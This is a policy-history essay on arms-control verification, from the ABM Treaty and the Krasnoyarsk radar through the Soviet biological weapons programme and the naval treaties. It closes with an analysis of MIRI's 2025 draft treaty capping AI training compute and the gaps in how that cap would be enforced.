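Rani, in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, a case study sympathetic to Track II talks, also does not give scientists the main credit. Rani thinks that Soviet leaders may well have accepted limits whether or not they believed that defences were destabilising, and that the scientists gave them a further reason for a policy they already had cause to favour.

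Fear of American technology better explains the timing. The scientists probably mattered more in shaping what Moscow asked for, since a government worried about falling behind could have demanded a larger allowance instead of a near-ban. The scientists could also answer the technical objections that had defeated Dobrynin. By 1972, Washington had met part of Kosygin's condition by limiting offensive missiles too, so his change of position was smaller than it looks.

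### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

In September 1979 the Soviet government approved several new early-warning radars, including one near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, to close a gap in coverage to the north-east. Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019) summarises how two Soviet insiders, Aleksandr Savel'yev and Nikolay Detinov, later explained the choice of site. A lawful site in the far north, such as Norilsk, had harsh weather and no infrastructure to support construction. The defence minister and the General Staff chose the inland site because it was cheaper. They prepared a cover story that the radar would track objects in space, a use the treaty allowed anywhere.

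American analysts identified the radar in July 1983. Judging by progress at similar sites, construction had begun two to two and a half years earlier (the National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR* (1984)). Cloud and the long Arctic night had delayed the discovery, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*. The radar stood 760 kilometres from the nearest border and faced across eastern Siberia. Its antennas were tilted back 20 degrees, like those of other Soviet early-warning radars, while those of the radars that managed Moscow's defences were tilted back 25 degrees.

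The analysts concluded that the radar was for early warning. The New York Times' *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'* (1986) reported that Defense Department officials preferred to stress that it might be the start of a nationwide shield. The treaty did not require them to settle the question, because an early-warning radar so far inland was illegal whatever else it could do. The consultants of 1946 had taken the same approach when they proposed to ban private uranium mines regardless of motive. But the treaty's exception for space tracking did depend on purpose, and Moscow used it to deny the breach for six years.

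Moscow also made counter-charges. *Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*, an internal paper of November 1987 from the National Security Archive, complained about American radars in Greenland and England and suggested mothballing them along with the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk. As a last resort, it proposed dismantling the Krasnoyarsk equipment if both countries promised to stay in the treaty for ten years. Two months earlier, Soviet officials had taken the unusual step of letting members of the US Congress tour the site.

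In August 1988 the United States declared that new nuclear arms agreements would be "impossible" until the radar was destroyed. It also said that it might call the radar a material breach, which would have given it legal grounds to abandon the treaty (*Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*, Los Angeles Times). The next month, in the memorandum *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, Nitze and Timbie wrote that both antennas and the buildings that held them would have to be destroyed, but that the power supply might stay. They wanted to make sure that Moscow could not rebuild the radar faster than the negotiators of 1972 had assumed.

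Gorbachev wanted a treaty on long-range missiles, and in September 1989 he promised to remove the radar without conditions. His foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament in October that the station, "as big as an Egyptian pyramid, directly and openly violated the ABM treaty". He implied that the military had misled the country's civilian leaders, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989). That may be true of the early years, but Shevardnadze had signed the 1987 bargaining paper. Demolition began in 1990.

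The satellites had taken more than two years to find one of the largest structures in Siberia. The delay did little harm because the radar never became operational. In terms of the repeated game, the Soviet Union had suffered the consequences of the breach before gaining anything from it. Nobody could force Moscow to dismantle the radar, but Washington could withhold an agreement that Gorbachev wanted.

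The treaty lasted about ten years longer than the Soviet Union. On 13 December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the six months' notice it required, and the United States withdrew on 13 June 2002. He argued that the country needed defences against smaller nuclear powers and terrorists. His government thereby dropped the idea that defences were dangerous, which had come largely from American experts.

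### Nuclear winter: the finding and its revision

In 1982 two atmospheric chemists, Paul Crutzen and John Birks, pointed out that a nuclear war would start enormous fires, and that the smoke might block sunlight. Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan calculated the effect on temperature in *Nuclear Winter*, published in *Science* in December 1983. Burning cities produce black soot, and the heat of the fires carries it high into the atmosphere, where it absorbs sunlight. This warms the upper air and cools the ground. Some of the soot may rise too high for rain to wash it out.

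The amount of light that gets through falls off exponentially. If τ is the cloud's optical depth, a measure of how much light it blocks, the fraction of direct light that passes from an overhead sun is

**e^(−τ).**

About 14% of the light gets through at τ = 2, and about 2% at τ = 4. Doubling the smoke in this range cuts the light to about a seventh, so a modest error in the smoke estimate can change the prediction from a cold summer to a catastrophe, or the reverse.

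Turco and his colleagues calculated that a war of several thousand megatons (a megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT) could lower land temperatures to between −15 and −25 °C. Even 100 megatons exploded over large cities might cause months of frost. Their model treated the atmosphere as a single vertical column, with no winds, seasons or oceans to moderate the cold. They acknowledged these limits, but Sagan had already announced the results in a popular magazine that October. He later argued that the superpowers should cut their arsenals below the level that might cause a climatic disaster.

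Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov, of the Soviet Academy's Computing Centre, ran a three-dimensional model that included winds and also found severe cooling over the northern continents. Soviet and American researchers compared findings by satellite link at a conference in Washington that autumn. The Soviet test was only partly independent, because Aleksandrov had worked with climate modellers in the United States, the program descended from an American one, and the assumptions about smoke were largely American.

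Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, of the National Center for Atmospheric Research, lowered the estimates in *Nuclear Winter Reappraised* (1986). Their three-dimensional model accounted for the heat of the oceans and for rain removing some of the smoke. In the model, summer temperatures on land fell by about ten degrees rather than thirty or more, and they saw no sharp threshold of the kind Sagan had proposed. They gave the original prediction of global apocalypse a "vanishingly low level of probability". But they still thought failed harvests could threaten people far from the fighting, since a few cold nights in the growing season can destroy a rice crop.

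Later work has moved partly back towards the first warning. In 2007 Alan Robock, Luke Oman and Stenchikov, by then working in the United States, used a modern climate model to simulate the effects of 150 million tonnes of smoke. In the simulation, the planet cooled by an average of seven to eight degrees, and the effects lasted for more than a decade because sunlight heated the smoke and made it rise into the stratosphere. In 2018 a Los Alamos team studying a war between India and Pakistan found that much less soot would get that high. Climate models now give fairly similar results for a given amount of high-altitude soot. Researchers still disagree about how much soot would reach that height, which depends on what burns and how fiercely.

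### Did it move anyone?

Ronald Reagan had heard the warning about nuclear winter. In February 1985 he reminded an interviewer that a volcanic eruption in the 1800s had brought snow in July, and asked what a whole nuclear exchange would do. But his policy differed from Sagan's, and the next month the Pentagon told Congress that the possibility of a nuclear winter strengthened the case for deterrence and for research on missile defence. Reagan had also disliked nuclear weapons long before 1983, so it is hard to attribute his later interest in abolishing them to the finding.

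The best evidence from the Soviet side is Gorbachev's own account. In 2000 he told the journalist Mark Hertsgaard that American and Russian models of nuclear winter had been "a great stimulus to us, to people of honor and morality, to act". He was recalling events from 15 years earlier, and by then had a reputation as a peacemaker to protect. He had other reasons to seek cuts, including the cost of the arms race and, from April 1986, the Chernobyl disaster. The Soviet stockpile kept growing until about 1986, when it reached some 40,000 warheads. The warning may have strengthened a view Gorbachev already held, but it is difficult to identify a decision that would have been different without it.

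American officials suspected a propaganda campaign. A US intelligence assessment of December 1984, *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter*, described how Moscow used the research to influence opinion abroad while it was trying to stop the deployment of new American missiles in Western Europe. Sergei Tretyakov, a Russian intelligence officer who defected in 2000, said that the KGB had invented the theory. He was repeating what others had told him, and the published record contradicts him. Crutzen worked in West Germany and Birks in Colorado, and Western laboratories tested the theory for years without Soviet help. Moscow did exploit the finding, but that does not affect whether it is correct.

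### What made a warning credible

McNamara was poorly placed to persuade Moscow because he ran the armed forces that Soviet missiles were meant to deter, and his proposal seemed likely to save the Pentagon money and preserve its lead. American physicists were more believable because many of them opposed their own government's plans. In 1968 Richard Garwin and Hans Bethe gained nothing from Washington by explaining in *Scientific American* how decoys and other simple tricks would defeat the American system.

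Even so, Soviet leaders heard the argument mainly from Soviet scientists. In 1987, for example, Gorbachev was refusing deep nuclear cuts unless Reagan kept his missile defence programme within the ABM Treaty. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, who had helped to design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and had just returned from seven years of internal exile for dissent, argued publicly that the American programme would never matter militarily. Two weeks later the leadership took the same view and dropped that condition, according to Physics Today's *Sakharov, Gorbachev, and nuclear reductions*. Sakharov had inside knowledge of the subject and no reason to favour the government. The leadership could also rely on a Central Committee review from around 1980, which had rejected a Soviet scheme for orbiting interceptors as too costly and too vulnerable, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

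The case against missile defence was easy to check, which helped to persuade Moscow. A Soviet physicist needed no American data to work out that a decoy balloon and a warhead follow the same path through space. Nuclear winter was harder to check, because anyone who used the American smoke estimates would repeat any errors in them. American and Chinese AI researchers face a similar difficulty today when the evidence of a danger comes from a model that only one company can run.

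Believing in nuclear winter would also have changed a government's interests more deeply. A leader who accepted it would expect a large first strike to ruin his own country's harvests even if the other side never fired back. That would lower the gain from attacking (T in the repeated game) without any treaty or inspector. But the other side would need to know that he had accepted it, and Washington had little evidence of what Soviet leaders believed, since Soviet scientists were publishing warnings about the climate while Soviet factories were still adding warheads.

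## The Biological Weapons Convention and the Soviet breach

In April 1972, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but provides for no inspectors. The Soviet Union had already decided to expand its programme, and other governments learned its full scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. The case gives governments strong reason to doubt promises they cannot check.

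### Why Nixon gave up germ weapons

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme on 25 November 1969. His advisers doubted that the weapons were much use, because germs act slowly, the wind can carry them the wrong way, and nuclear weapons could already deter a germ attack. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* suggests another motive, the fear that hostile poor countries would acquire biological weapons as a cheap counter to the American nuclear arsenal.

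By this reasoning, the United States was better off without the weapons whatever Moscow did, so it had little reason to insist on inspectors when Britain proposed a treaty. The British draft banned research and included on-site verification. The United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions when they negotiated the final text, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, a summary from CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland. Moscow had resisted foreign inspectors since 1946, and a demand for them might well have ended the talks.

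Under the convention, whether an activity is legal depends on its purpose. Members may not keep germs or toxins in types or quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A laboratory may therefore grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. The American atomic plan of 1946 avoided a rule based on purpose by banning private uranium mines, but a similar ban in microbiology would close vaccine factories.

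A member that suspects another of a breach can ask for consultations and, if these fail, ask the UN Security Council to investigate. Members promise to cooperate with any investigation the Council starts, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). But the Soviet Union could have vetoed any investigation of itself. In 2022, Russia became the first country to ask the Council for an investigation, accusing the United States of running weapons laboratories in Ukraine. Only China voted with Russia, and the three Western permanent members voted against.

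### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union had worked on germ weapons since the 1920s. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes a secret 1971 edict that ordered a new programme based on genetic engineering. The edict created Biopreparat, which passed for a civilian drug and biotechnology enterprise but reported to the military. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov, who had access to Brezhnev, had pressed for the programme, partly because Soviet biology was far behind the West and needed money. He is supposed to have said that the Communist Party leadership would never pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support", though Zilinskas says the quotation may be apocryphal.

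Five military facilities worked on Soviet biological weapons, as did nearly 50 institutes and factories under civilian cover, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* (Issues in Science and Technology). *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) puts the workforce at tens of thousands at its peak. The scientists bred anthrax that resisted several drugs and altered plague bacteria so that standard tests would miss an infection until it was advanced. A factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, had 20,000-litre fermenters.

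Biopreparat used layers of cover stories. Its institutes told the public that they did civilian research, which was partly true, and told many of their own staff that the secret part was defensive. At Vector, a virus institute in Siberia, about 30 of the 4,200 employees had clearance to know that the work was offensive. Some of the others must have guessed, but an inspector who interviewed them might have heard many sincere denials.

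The Soviet Union may have gained less from the breach than the size of its program suggests. Its military stockpiled only older, unmodified germs and never perfected a missile warhead to carry them. Historians still do not know whom the Soviets planned to attack. The United States had already decided it could do without such weapons, so it lost little by complying. It would have lost much more if the treaty had banned a weapon it relied on.

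### The anthrax deaths at Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, at least 66 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, while American officials suspected that spores had leaked from Compound 19, a military laboratory in the city. The meat explanation had some support, because sheep and cattle south of the city had caught anthrax that spring. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) acknowledge in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* that the American scientists who later disproved this explanation found it plausible when two Soviet physicians presented it in the United States in 1988.

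The team visited the city in 1992 and 1993. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the researchers used a list of the dead, gravestones, pathologists' notes and interviews with families. They plotted where 66 patients had probably been in the daytime during the first week of April. Sixty were in a narrow strip that ran about four kilometres south from Compound 19. Five patients who lived and worked elsewhere had attended army classes inside the strip, starting on Monday 2 April. The wind blew along the strip for most of that day and hardly ever did so again that month. The villages where animals had died lay on the same line, up to 50 kilometres away, and infected meat would not have spread the disease along the path of the wind.

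Very little anthrax had escaped. About 2% of the workers in one workshop 2.8 kilometres downwind died. If people differ greatly in how easily they catch anthrax, inhaling nine spores each could explain these deaths, and the laboratory would have released only a few milligrams. If everyone is equally susceptible, the release must have been about 150 times larger, nearly a gram.

But the leak did not prove a breach of the convention. Officers at the laboratory said they had been developing a vaccine, which is legal, and vaccine researchers may also need airborne spores to test a vaccine on animals. Meselson and colleagues left open what the laboratory had been doing.

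### Two defectors and an admission

Evidence of the programme's purpose came from people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, uses internal Soviet papers to trace what happened next. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry proposed exchanging some information with Washington. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that this would contradict all the earlier Soviet denials, and the ministry backed down. After the British and American ambassadors protested in May, a Politburo colleague sent Gorbachev a misleading account of the programme. The talking points Foreign Minister Shevardnadze used with his American counterpart in August included the sentence "We have no biological weapons".

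The British and American governments kept their protest private. They wanted Gorbachev's help with arms cuts and German reunification, and did not want to weaken him at home. So they hesitated to punish the Soviet Union even after they had detected the breach.

The second important defector, Biopreparat's deputy director Ken Alibek, moved to the United States in 1992. He told PBS Frontline that the Sverdlovsk leak happened because workers forgot to replace a filter in an exhaust system. Also in 1992, President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, admitted that the Soviet Union had broken the convention and ordered the offensive work to stop. His successor, Vladimir Putin, withdrew the admission. Russia now says the Soviet programme was purely defensive.

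### Did Moscow think the American renunciation was a trick?

The United States destroyed its biological weapons with reporters watching, and in August 1972 it let Soviet officials tour laboratories that it was converting to cancer research. Boris Petrovsky, the Soviet health minister who led the group, complained that the visit was superficial. His complaint was fair, because a tour of one converted laboratory cannot rule out a secret laboratory elsewhere.

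Until the middle of 1971, American intelligence had also used double agents to tell the Soviet Union, falsely, that a secret biological programme had survived Nixon's order. In *Polyakov's Run*, Garthoff (2000) asked whether the deceivers had been too clever. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who wrote the main history of the Soviet programme, call the operation "a horrendous mistake", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. They think it may have reinforced what Soviet officials already believed and may have led them to produce more anthrax.

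All the former Soviet weapons scientists whom the two historians asked had heard at KGB briefings that the Americans were cheating. Innocent American publications could also look sinister. In 1970 an American army journal printed an article about "ethnic weapons", germs or chemicals that would harm only certain races. A Soviet military journal would rarely have printed such an article without official approval, and Zilinskas thinks Soviet officers probably assumed that the American article had been approved too.

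There are good reasons to doubt that this belief caused the programme. No available Politburo document mentions the false American reports, and none of the scientists the historians interviewed had heard of them. Zilinskas thinks that the heads of Soviet intelligence, who saw the raw reports, must have known that the American programme had ended. Ovchinnikov wanted money for biology, and the general who ran the older weapons programme, Yefim Smirnov, wanted to save it from colleagues who thought it useless. The claim that the Americans had a secret programme would have helped both men make their case. Some officials probably believed the claim, and others found it useful.

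Nixon's decision may even have helped Smirnov's opponents for a time, because he justified it with their own argument, that the weapons lacked military value. But they could not prove that he meant it. A government that distrusts a rival's warning or concession will look for the advantage behind it, and officials who want larger budgets can usually suggest one.

### Why inspection failed in the 1990s

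American and British experts first visited Biopreparat sites in January 1991 and came away more suspicious. In September 1992 Russia promised them access to its military laboratories too, but it never opened the main ones. The arrangement was reciprocal, and Russian officials demanded visits to American military laboratories overseas. They also insisted on settling definitions and rules before anyone entered Russia's military sites. The visits had stopped by 1996.

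Members of the convention began negotiating a verification protocol in 1995. Under the draft, countries would have declared their most relevant laboratories and factories, and an international body would have visited them and investigated suspicious sites. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspections would expose military and commercial secrets without catching cheats. Other countries still disagreed about export controls and the scope of visits, but the American refusal ended the talks. In September 2025 President Trump proposed using AI to check compliance, though the convention still has no inspectorate.

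The American objection had some force, because a vaccine factory and a weapons factory can use the same fermenters and the same germs. Suppose a country has 1,000 laboratories and factories that could make weapons, and five of them do. Inspectors suspect four of those five, but also 5% of the 995 innocent sites, or about 50. Only about 7% of the 54 or so suspected sites would be guilty. A government accused on such evidence could deny the charge with some confidence, and most of the accusations would fall on innocent sites.

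The United States had the same problem with its own research. In September 2001 The New York Times reported that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb to learn how to defend against it. Officials considered this lawful, but they would surely have been alarmed to find a similar device in a Russian laboratory.

However, inspectors can look at quantities as well as intentions. After Iraq's defeat in 1991, a UN commission traced the country's purchases and found that it had imported nearly 40 tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals needed. Iraq admitted in 1995 that it had made biological weapons. The commission had unusually broad powers over a defeated country, and no great power would accept them in peacetime.

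Even the prospect of inspection affected the Soviet programme. In 1986 the Politburo began planning to destroy the germ stockpiles and the machines that filled bombs, because it expected that a chemical weapons treaty might soon bring foreigners to Soviet sites. The military delayed the destruction for years, and the research continued. The leaders evidently thought a laboratory would be easier to explain to visitors than a stockpile.

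### Why chemical weapons have inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty the Politburo was expecting, opened for signature in 1993. Members declare their weapons and relevant factories to an organisation in The Hague, whose inspectors check the declarations and watch the weapons being destroyed. By July 2023 members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, more than 70,000 tonnes.

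Chemical weapons are easier to count than biological ones. An army needs tonnes of nerve agent, and the Chemical Weapons Convention lists the main ingredients and sets quantities above which a factory must report them. Germs multiply, so a country could destroy its whole stock and grow another from a single vial. The chemical industry had also helped to design the chemical inspections, whereas American drug companies feared that biological weapons inspectors would learn their trade secrets.

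Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention cannot find everything. Syria joined the convention in 2013 under threat of American air strikes and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which inspectors removed or destroyed. It kept some secret, and its air force used the nerve agent sarin again in 2017. The convention has no military force to punish such a breach, and Russia protected Syria in the Security Council. Still, Syria had lost most of its chemical arsenal, whereas the Soviet Union lost none of its biological weapons under the Biological Weapons Convention.

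### Japan leaves the naval treaty

Fifty years before the biological convention, the main naval powers agreed on limits that were much easier to observe. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. New battleships could not exceed 35,000 tons. The treaty had no inspectors, but a battleship takes years to build and is hard to hide. Smaller cheating occurred because observers could count ships from shore but not weigh them. In 1936, when an Italian cruiser stopped at Gibraltar for repairs, the British discovered that it was well over the limit for cruisers.

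Japan resented its smaller share. In December 1934 it gave the two years' notice that the treaty required, and the limits expired at the end of 1936. In November 1937 it began building the battleship *Yamato*, nearly twice the old maximum size. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* cites both this treaty and the biological convention in arguing against a binding AI agreement. According to the paper, Japan gained because the other navies had planned around limits that Japan no longer recognised.

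This overstates what Japan gained. *Yamato* entered service in December 1941, seven years after the notice. In 1937, after Japan refused a new limit on gun size, the United States decided to put larger guns on its next battleships. In 1940, Congress voted to expand the fleet by about 70%. The treaty had also held back the United States, which could build far more ships than Japan. Its members lost some years of construction, but they knew when the limits would end and could prepare.

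Verification is mainly useful against secret breaches like the Soviet one, which lasted 17 years before Pasechnik exposed it. It helps much less against an open exit like Japan's, because the departing country announces it. Whether the remaining members then have time to respond depends on the length of the notice and how quickly they can build what they had given up. Inspectors could still warn them of preparations made before the notice. But Japan started designing *Yamato* while the limits were in force, and the treaty did not forbid design work.

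## A draft treaty that caps the size of AI training, 2025

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest published draft of an AI treaty. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that has warned for years that superintelligence could kill everyone, and follows a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a halt to work on superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely, which might take decades. Unlike the naval treaty, it would ban much of the design work as well as the building.

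MIRI argues that a halt is justified even if disaster is not certain. It says that many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10%, and that governments impose strict safeguards on nuclear plants against far smaller risks. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already set out a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, but the MIRI draft has fifteen articles with numbers and deadlines, so readers can work out what it would do.

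An Executive Council would govern the agreement. It would start with two members, the United States and China, and could act only when both agreed. A Coalition Technical Body under the council would track chips, monitor training and update the definitions. The body's director-general could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

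### The limits on training

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval, and inspectors monitor it |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

For a run in the middle band, the developer would first show the technical body all its code and training data. An American and a Chinese inspector at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The run could use only methods on an approved list, and the technical body could pause it if the model began to show worrying abilities. The director-general could exempt work such as medical AI or self-driving cars, unless the council objected.

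The ban would cover training runs well below the frontier. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the limit. By 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). People could keep using these older models.

Scher and his colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. The draft treaty caps the number of training operations instead, because that can be estimated in advance and checked from outside. The number is a rough guide to a model's ability, since good data and algorithms can make a small model better than a large one, and engineers still disagree about how to count operations. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* acknowledges that nobody knows how many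 operations superintelligence would take, and calls it a gamble to assume that 10^24 is too few.

Under the draft, unauthorised training above the limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence", so a developer could not defend itself by claiming harmless intentions. The American plan of 1946 treated private uranium mines in the same way.

### Why sixteen chips

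Any group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s would have to sit in a facility that inspectors monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would break the rule by accident. The number is low because a small cluster can still finish a large run if it has enough time:

**time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × operations per second × share of capacity used).**

Sixteen H100s, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and running at 40% use, as assumed earlier, perform 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second. At that rate, they reach 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days and 10^24 in about five years.

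These figures assume a common 16-bit number format, chips that run continuously, and a model small enough to fit in the chips' memory. Scher and colleagues assume 50% use and an 8-bit format, which doubles the speed of an H100. On those assumptions, the two runs take 7.3 days and two years. The difference matters because a patient group might well keep a secret project going for two years.

The times fall quickly for larger clusters. The table keeps the 40% assumption and prices the chips at the 2025 rate.

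| H100s | Cost of the chips | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | $0.5 million | 18 days | 5 years |
| 100 | $3 million | 3 days | 9 to 10 months |
| 1,000 | $31 million | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | $310 million | 42 minutes | 3 days |

Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips. They are unsure about a cluster of 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 may be quite hard to find. MIRI concedes that the 16-chip limit "probably isn't reliably monitorable". A government could therefore spend $31 million on a cluster that outsiders might miss and break the ban in a month.

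But a training run of 10^24 FLOP would probably not be dangerous in itself, since existing models were trained with more. If a dangerous model took 10^26 FLOP, the same 1,000 chips would need about eight years to train it. The low cap gives inspectors time to catch a violator before it can train a dangerous model, provided that such a model still takes far more compute than the cap allows.

The draft is less clear about how soon the rule would apply. Its fifth article gives governments 120 days to gather all the covered chips, but according to an appendix, gathering the clusters of 16 to 100 chips is expected to take two years. In April 2026, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* added a limit on memory, to make it harder to train a model on many small clusters linked over the internet.

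### Who would enforce each article

| Subject | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|
| Banned research | Each government, against people in its own territory |
| Disputes and breaches | The council, by consensus |
| Urgent threats | Any member, alone if necessary |
| Countries outside the agreement | Members, through trade controls and in the end by force |
| Withdrawal | The departing country, under supervision, with the threat of force behind it |

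A government accused of a breach would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it. If the answer did not satisfy the accuser, the council could order a short-notice inspection, demand that the offender give up chips, or call for sanctions. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year, the same number the INF Treaty initially allowed.

The council decides by consensus, with no exception for a member accused of a breach. China could block an inspection of a suspicious site in China, or a finding that it had broken the agreement, and the United States could do the same. Each would have a veto like the one it holds on the UN Security Council. Inspectors would already be present at declared data centres, so the veto would do the most harm at undeclared sites, where the agreement most needs inspectors.

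To get around the veto, the draft would let a member use force without asking the council first if it had "credible evidence" that someone was trying to build superintelligence. These "Protective Actions" include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and bombing data centres. The member would normally have to try sanctions first and keep the attack narrow. Members would promise not to retaliate against an attack that met the draft's conditions. The council would review each attack afterwards, but the United States and China could each veto the verdict on their own attacks.

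The draft bases these attacks on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article refers to a state that has suffered an armed attack. Training a model is not an armed attack, and the Charter prevails over any treaty that conflicts with it. An earlier version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that its drafters were not well versed in international law.

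Abecassis describes the arrangement as a defensive military coalition, like those that former enemies have formed against a common threat. The comparison fits what the two powers might do to a small country outside the agreement, but it fits much less well when one of them is the suspect. An American strike on a Chinese data centre could start a nuclear war, and a promise made years earlier not to retaliate would reassure nobody. Sanctions and the loss of the other side's restraint are more believable penalties.

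Countries outside the treaty would lose access to AI chips and the machines that make them. MIRI argues that few could then train a frontier model, because a handful of companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea supply the essential parts. Members could buy chips and use them under supervision, so joining would bring a benefit, as joining the Montreal Protocol did. The threat of losing access would weaken if outsiders learned to train capable models with very few chips.

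A country could leave on 12 months' notice by citing "extraordinary events", the phrase that North Korea used to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Before leaving, it would have to surrender or disable its covered chips and its equipment for making advanced chips. A superpower that had decided to race for superintelligence would be very unlikely to do that willingly. Scher and colleagues suggest stronger measures, such as switches that would let each country shut down the other's chips, but leave them out of the draft. Neither government is likely to give its main rival such a switch.

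### Six stages

The two countries would not sign all this at once. An appendix describes six stages, which Scher and colleagues call a hypothetical scenario.

1. The presidents promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other essential systems. Each country starts to track its own chips.
2. Officials open secure channels, warn each other of large training runs, and once a year exchange confidential information about their most important AI systems and data centres.
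3. The governments negotiate limits and try out methods of verification.
4. The agreement takes effect.
5. Researchers work on making superintelligence safe, while governments prepare for its effects on jobs and power.
6. The world builds it.

The incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 belongs to the second stage. The early steps expose less than the uranium survey of 1946 would have, because satellites can already photograph the largest data centres. These steps also let each side test the other before it risks much. But developers could go on training larger models through the first three stages, and MIRI chose its thresholds assuming the agreement would take effect within a year or two.

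### A fixed cap buys more every year

Researchers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with fewer operations, so a cap of 10^24 FLOP would permit better models each year. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number of operations needed falls by a factor of three each year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) puts the factor at about 3.5, while Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that the requirement falls several-fold, possibly tenfold or more. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (December 2025), Scher compared models' test scores with the compute used to train them. One way of averaging the results gave a factor of 16 a year and another gave 60. He expected about 20 for the next year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lay between 2 and 200.

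If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, a run of 10^22 FLOP will match one of today's 10^24 FLOP runs after log 100 ÷ log g years. To keep the same protection, the 16-chip limit would have to fall by the same factor each year.

| Yearly improvement | Time until 10^22 FLOP does the work of 10^24 | 16-chip limit after one year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 years | About 5 chips |
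| 20 times | 1.5 years | Less than 1 chip |
| 60 times | 1.1 years | About a quarter of a chip |

A year and a half from now, at the middle rate, a developer with 16 unmonitored chips could do in 18 days what the treaty bans today. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that limits on compute would probably become unworkable if a single home graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

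Scher and colleagues reply that this is why they would ban the research too. A cap on compute might slow research by itself, since researchers need chips for their experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* uses a model in which halving the growth of compute also halves the growth in the length of task that AI can complete. But Barnett (2025), one of the draft treaty's four authors, studied 36 improvements behind two leading models in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* and found that researchers could have developed half of them with no more than eight H100s. His figure counts every improvement equally, and the half that needed more compute may have mattered more. Even so, it is good evidence that a cap alone would leave much of the research unaffected.

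### Starting from a finished model

A cap on new training does little about the models that already exist. By the middle of 2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than the limit of 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. Sixteen unmonitored chips could give one of these models another 10^22 FLOP of training in 18 days, or reach the 10^23 limit on further training in six months. A developer gets much more from that amount of training by starting with a strong model than by starting from scratch.

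Models can also do better on hard problems when they use more compute on each answer. This is inference, which does not count towards any of the thresholds. Inspectors would check that chips in monitored facilities were running permitted work, but it is harder to tell whether a finished model is doing something dangerous than whether someone is training a new one.

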